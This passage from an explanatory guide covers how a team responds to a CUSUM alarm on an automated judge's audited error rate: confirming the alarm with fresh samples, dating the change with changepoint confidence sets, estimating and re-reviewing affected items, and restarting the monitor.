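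As when re-marking old audits, the expert should get these items mixed with others that the first auditor marked as correct, and shouldn't know which are which. The team should also look for simpler faults, such as a batch uploaded twice or items an auditor picked by hand.

A fresh sample can then show whether the problem is still there. If the team audits 1,000 new items at once, it should find about 20 errors if the error rate is 2% and about 40 if it is 4%. With a cut-off of 29 errors, the team would reach the wrong conclusion only about 3% of the time in either case. Reading the additional errors also helps with the search for a cause described in the previous sections.

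The team can act before it knows the cause. At 4%, each day of investigation lets through 1,000 extra errors. The team could go back to an earlier version of the judge, hold items that have not yet reached customers, or send the riskiest tasks to experts until it finds the cause. In the simulated company, all the high-scoring changes went back to A/B tests after an alarm.

### Dating the change

The alarm comes some time after the error rate rises, so the team has to estimate when the rise began. With a CUSUM, a simple estimate is the first audit after the sum was last at zero. In the earlier example of 118 audits, a threshold of 1.5 would have caused an alarm at audit 38. The sum was last at zero after audit 10, so the estimated start is audit 11. This starting point gives the strongest evidence for a rise.

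The estimate can be wrong in both directions. A few chance errors just before the rise make it too early, and a lucky run of correct items just after the rise can take the sum back to zero and make it too late. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, therefore construct a set of plausible dates, which works with any method of detection. In its simplest form, it tests each possible date t with two kinds of bet:

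- One works backwards from t and bets that the audits just before it already came from the higher error rate.
- The other works forwards from t and bets that the audits from t onwards still came from the lower rate.

If either bet wins too much, t is probably not the date of the change, and the method drops it. The dates that remain form the confidence set.

When the alarm is real, a 95% set contains the true date of the change at least 95% of the time. The guarantee can't cover false alarms, because if the change hasn't happened yet, no date before the alarm can be right. The set therefore doesn't help the team decide whether the alarm is false. If the monitor also limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, the set contains the true date at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time overall.

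Saha and Ramdas tested the method on simulated measurements whose average rose by one standard deviation. The alarm came about 13 observations after the change, and the 90% confidence sets for the date of the change contained 9 to 12 dates on average. When the method knew only a range for the averages before and after the change, the delays and set sizes both grew to between 15 and 25. The uncertainty about the date was thus about as large as the delay. An older method by Wu, which builds an interval around the CUSUM's last zero, contained the true date less often than intended.

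*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a later method that doesn't assume any error rates. It compares each result with the others on the same side of the suspected date, and requires only that the order of results carries no information within the period before the change or the period after it. The method may be less useful for yes-or-no audits than for graded ones, because about 98% of yes-or-no results are identical and it breaks ties at random.

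The team can treat everything before the earliest plausible date of the change as unaffected and inspect what came later. Items after the latest plausible date almost certainly come from the new conditions, so they are the best ones for studying the fault or recalibrating the judge.

### Counting and re-reviewing the bad items

Suppose the error rate is estimated to have risen 750 audits before the alarm. The judge has accepted about 75,000 items since then. At an error rate of 4%, about 3,000 of them are wrong, 1,500 more than at the usual rate of 2%.

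The team shouldn't take the 4% from the audits that caused the alarm, because an alarm tends to come when errors happen to cluster. With the same threshold of 6.7, an alarm only 400 audits after the last zero requires at least 21 errors, or 5.3% of those audits, even if the true rate is 4%. Saha and Ramdas (2025) correct for this by calculating a confidence sequence from each plausible date up to the alarm and keeping every error rate that appears in any of them. The resulting range can be wide, and a faster alarm widens it because fewer audits come from after the change.

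A new random sample from the affected period is simpler and usually more precise. If the team audits another 1,000 of the 75,000 items and finds 40 errors, probably between about 2,200 and 4,100 of the 75,000 are wrong.

Experts who check 500 items a day would need 150 days to review all 75,000, so the team has to choose which ones to review. If the fault began with a new version of the judge, the team can run the old version on the same items and review those it rejects. If it rejects 4%, or 3,000 items, the review takes six days. The experts should also audit a random sample of the other 72,000 to estimate how many errors remain. When mistakes could do serious harm, the review should go back to the earliest plausible date for the start of the fault instead of the best estimate, although each additional day adds 50,000 items.

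### Restarting the monitor

After a repair, the team needs evidence that it worked. If the error rate is back to 2%, about 1,540 audits are enough to show that it is below 3%, as calculated in an earlier section. These take three days at the usual pace, but less than one if the team temporarily audits 2,000 items a day.

Hubig and colleagues point out that resetting a CUSUM to zero makes sense only if someone has investigated the alarm and fixed the problem, which is hard to guarantee in a hospital. On one of their measures, seven hospitals had more than one alarm within the year, possibly because nobody had corrected the original fault. If the team isn't sure the problem is fixed, it can restart the CUSUM with a headstart, as with a new judge.

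If the investigation finds a lasting change that the team decides to accept, such as a new customer with harder tasks, the team should estimate a new baseline using only audits made after the change. If the investigation finds no change, the team can restart from zero and record a false alarm. It can later use these records to check the baseline. If false alarms come every three months when the team designed for one every 320 days, the usual error rate may be 2.2% instead of 2%.
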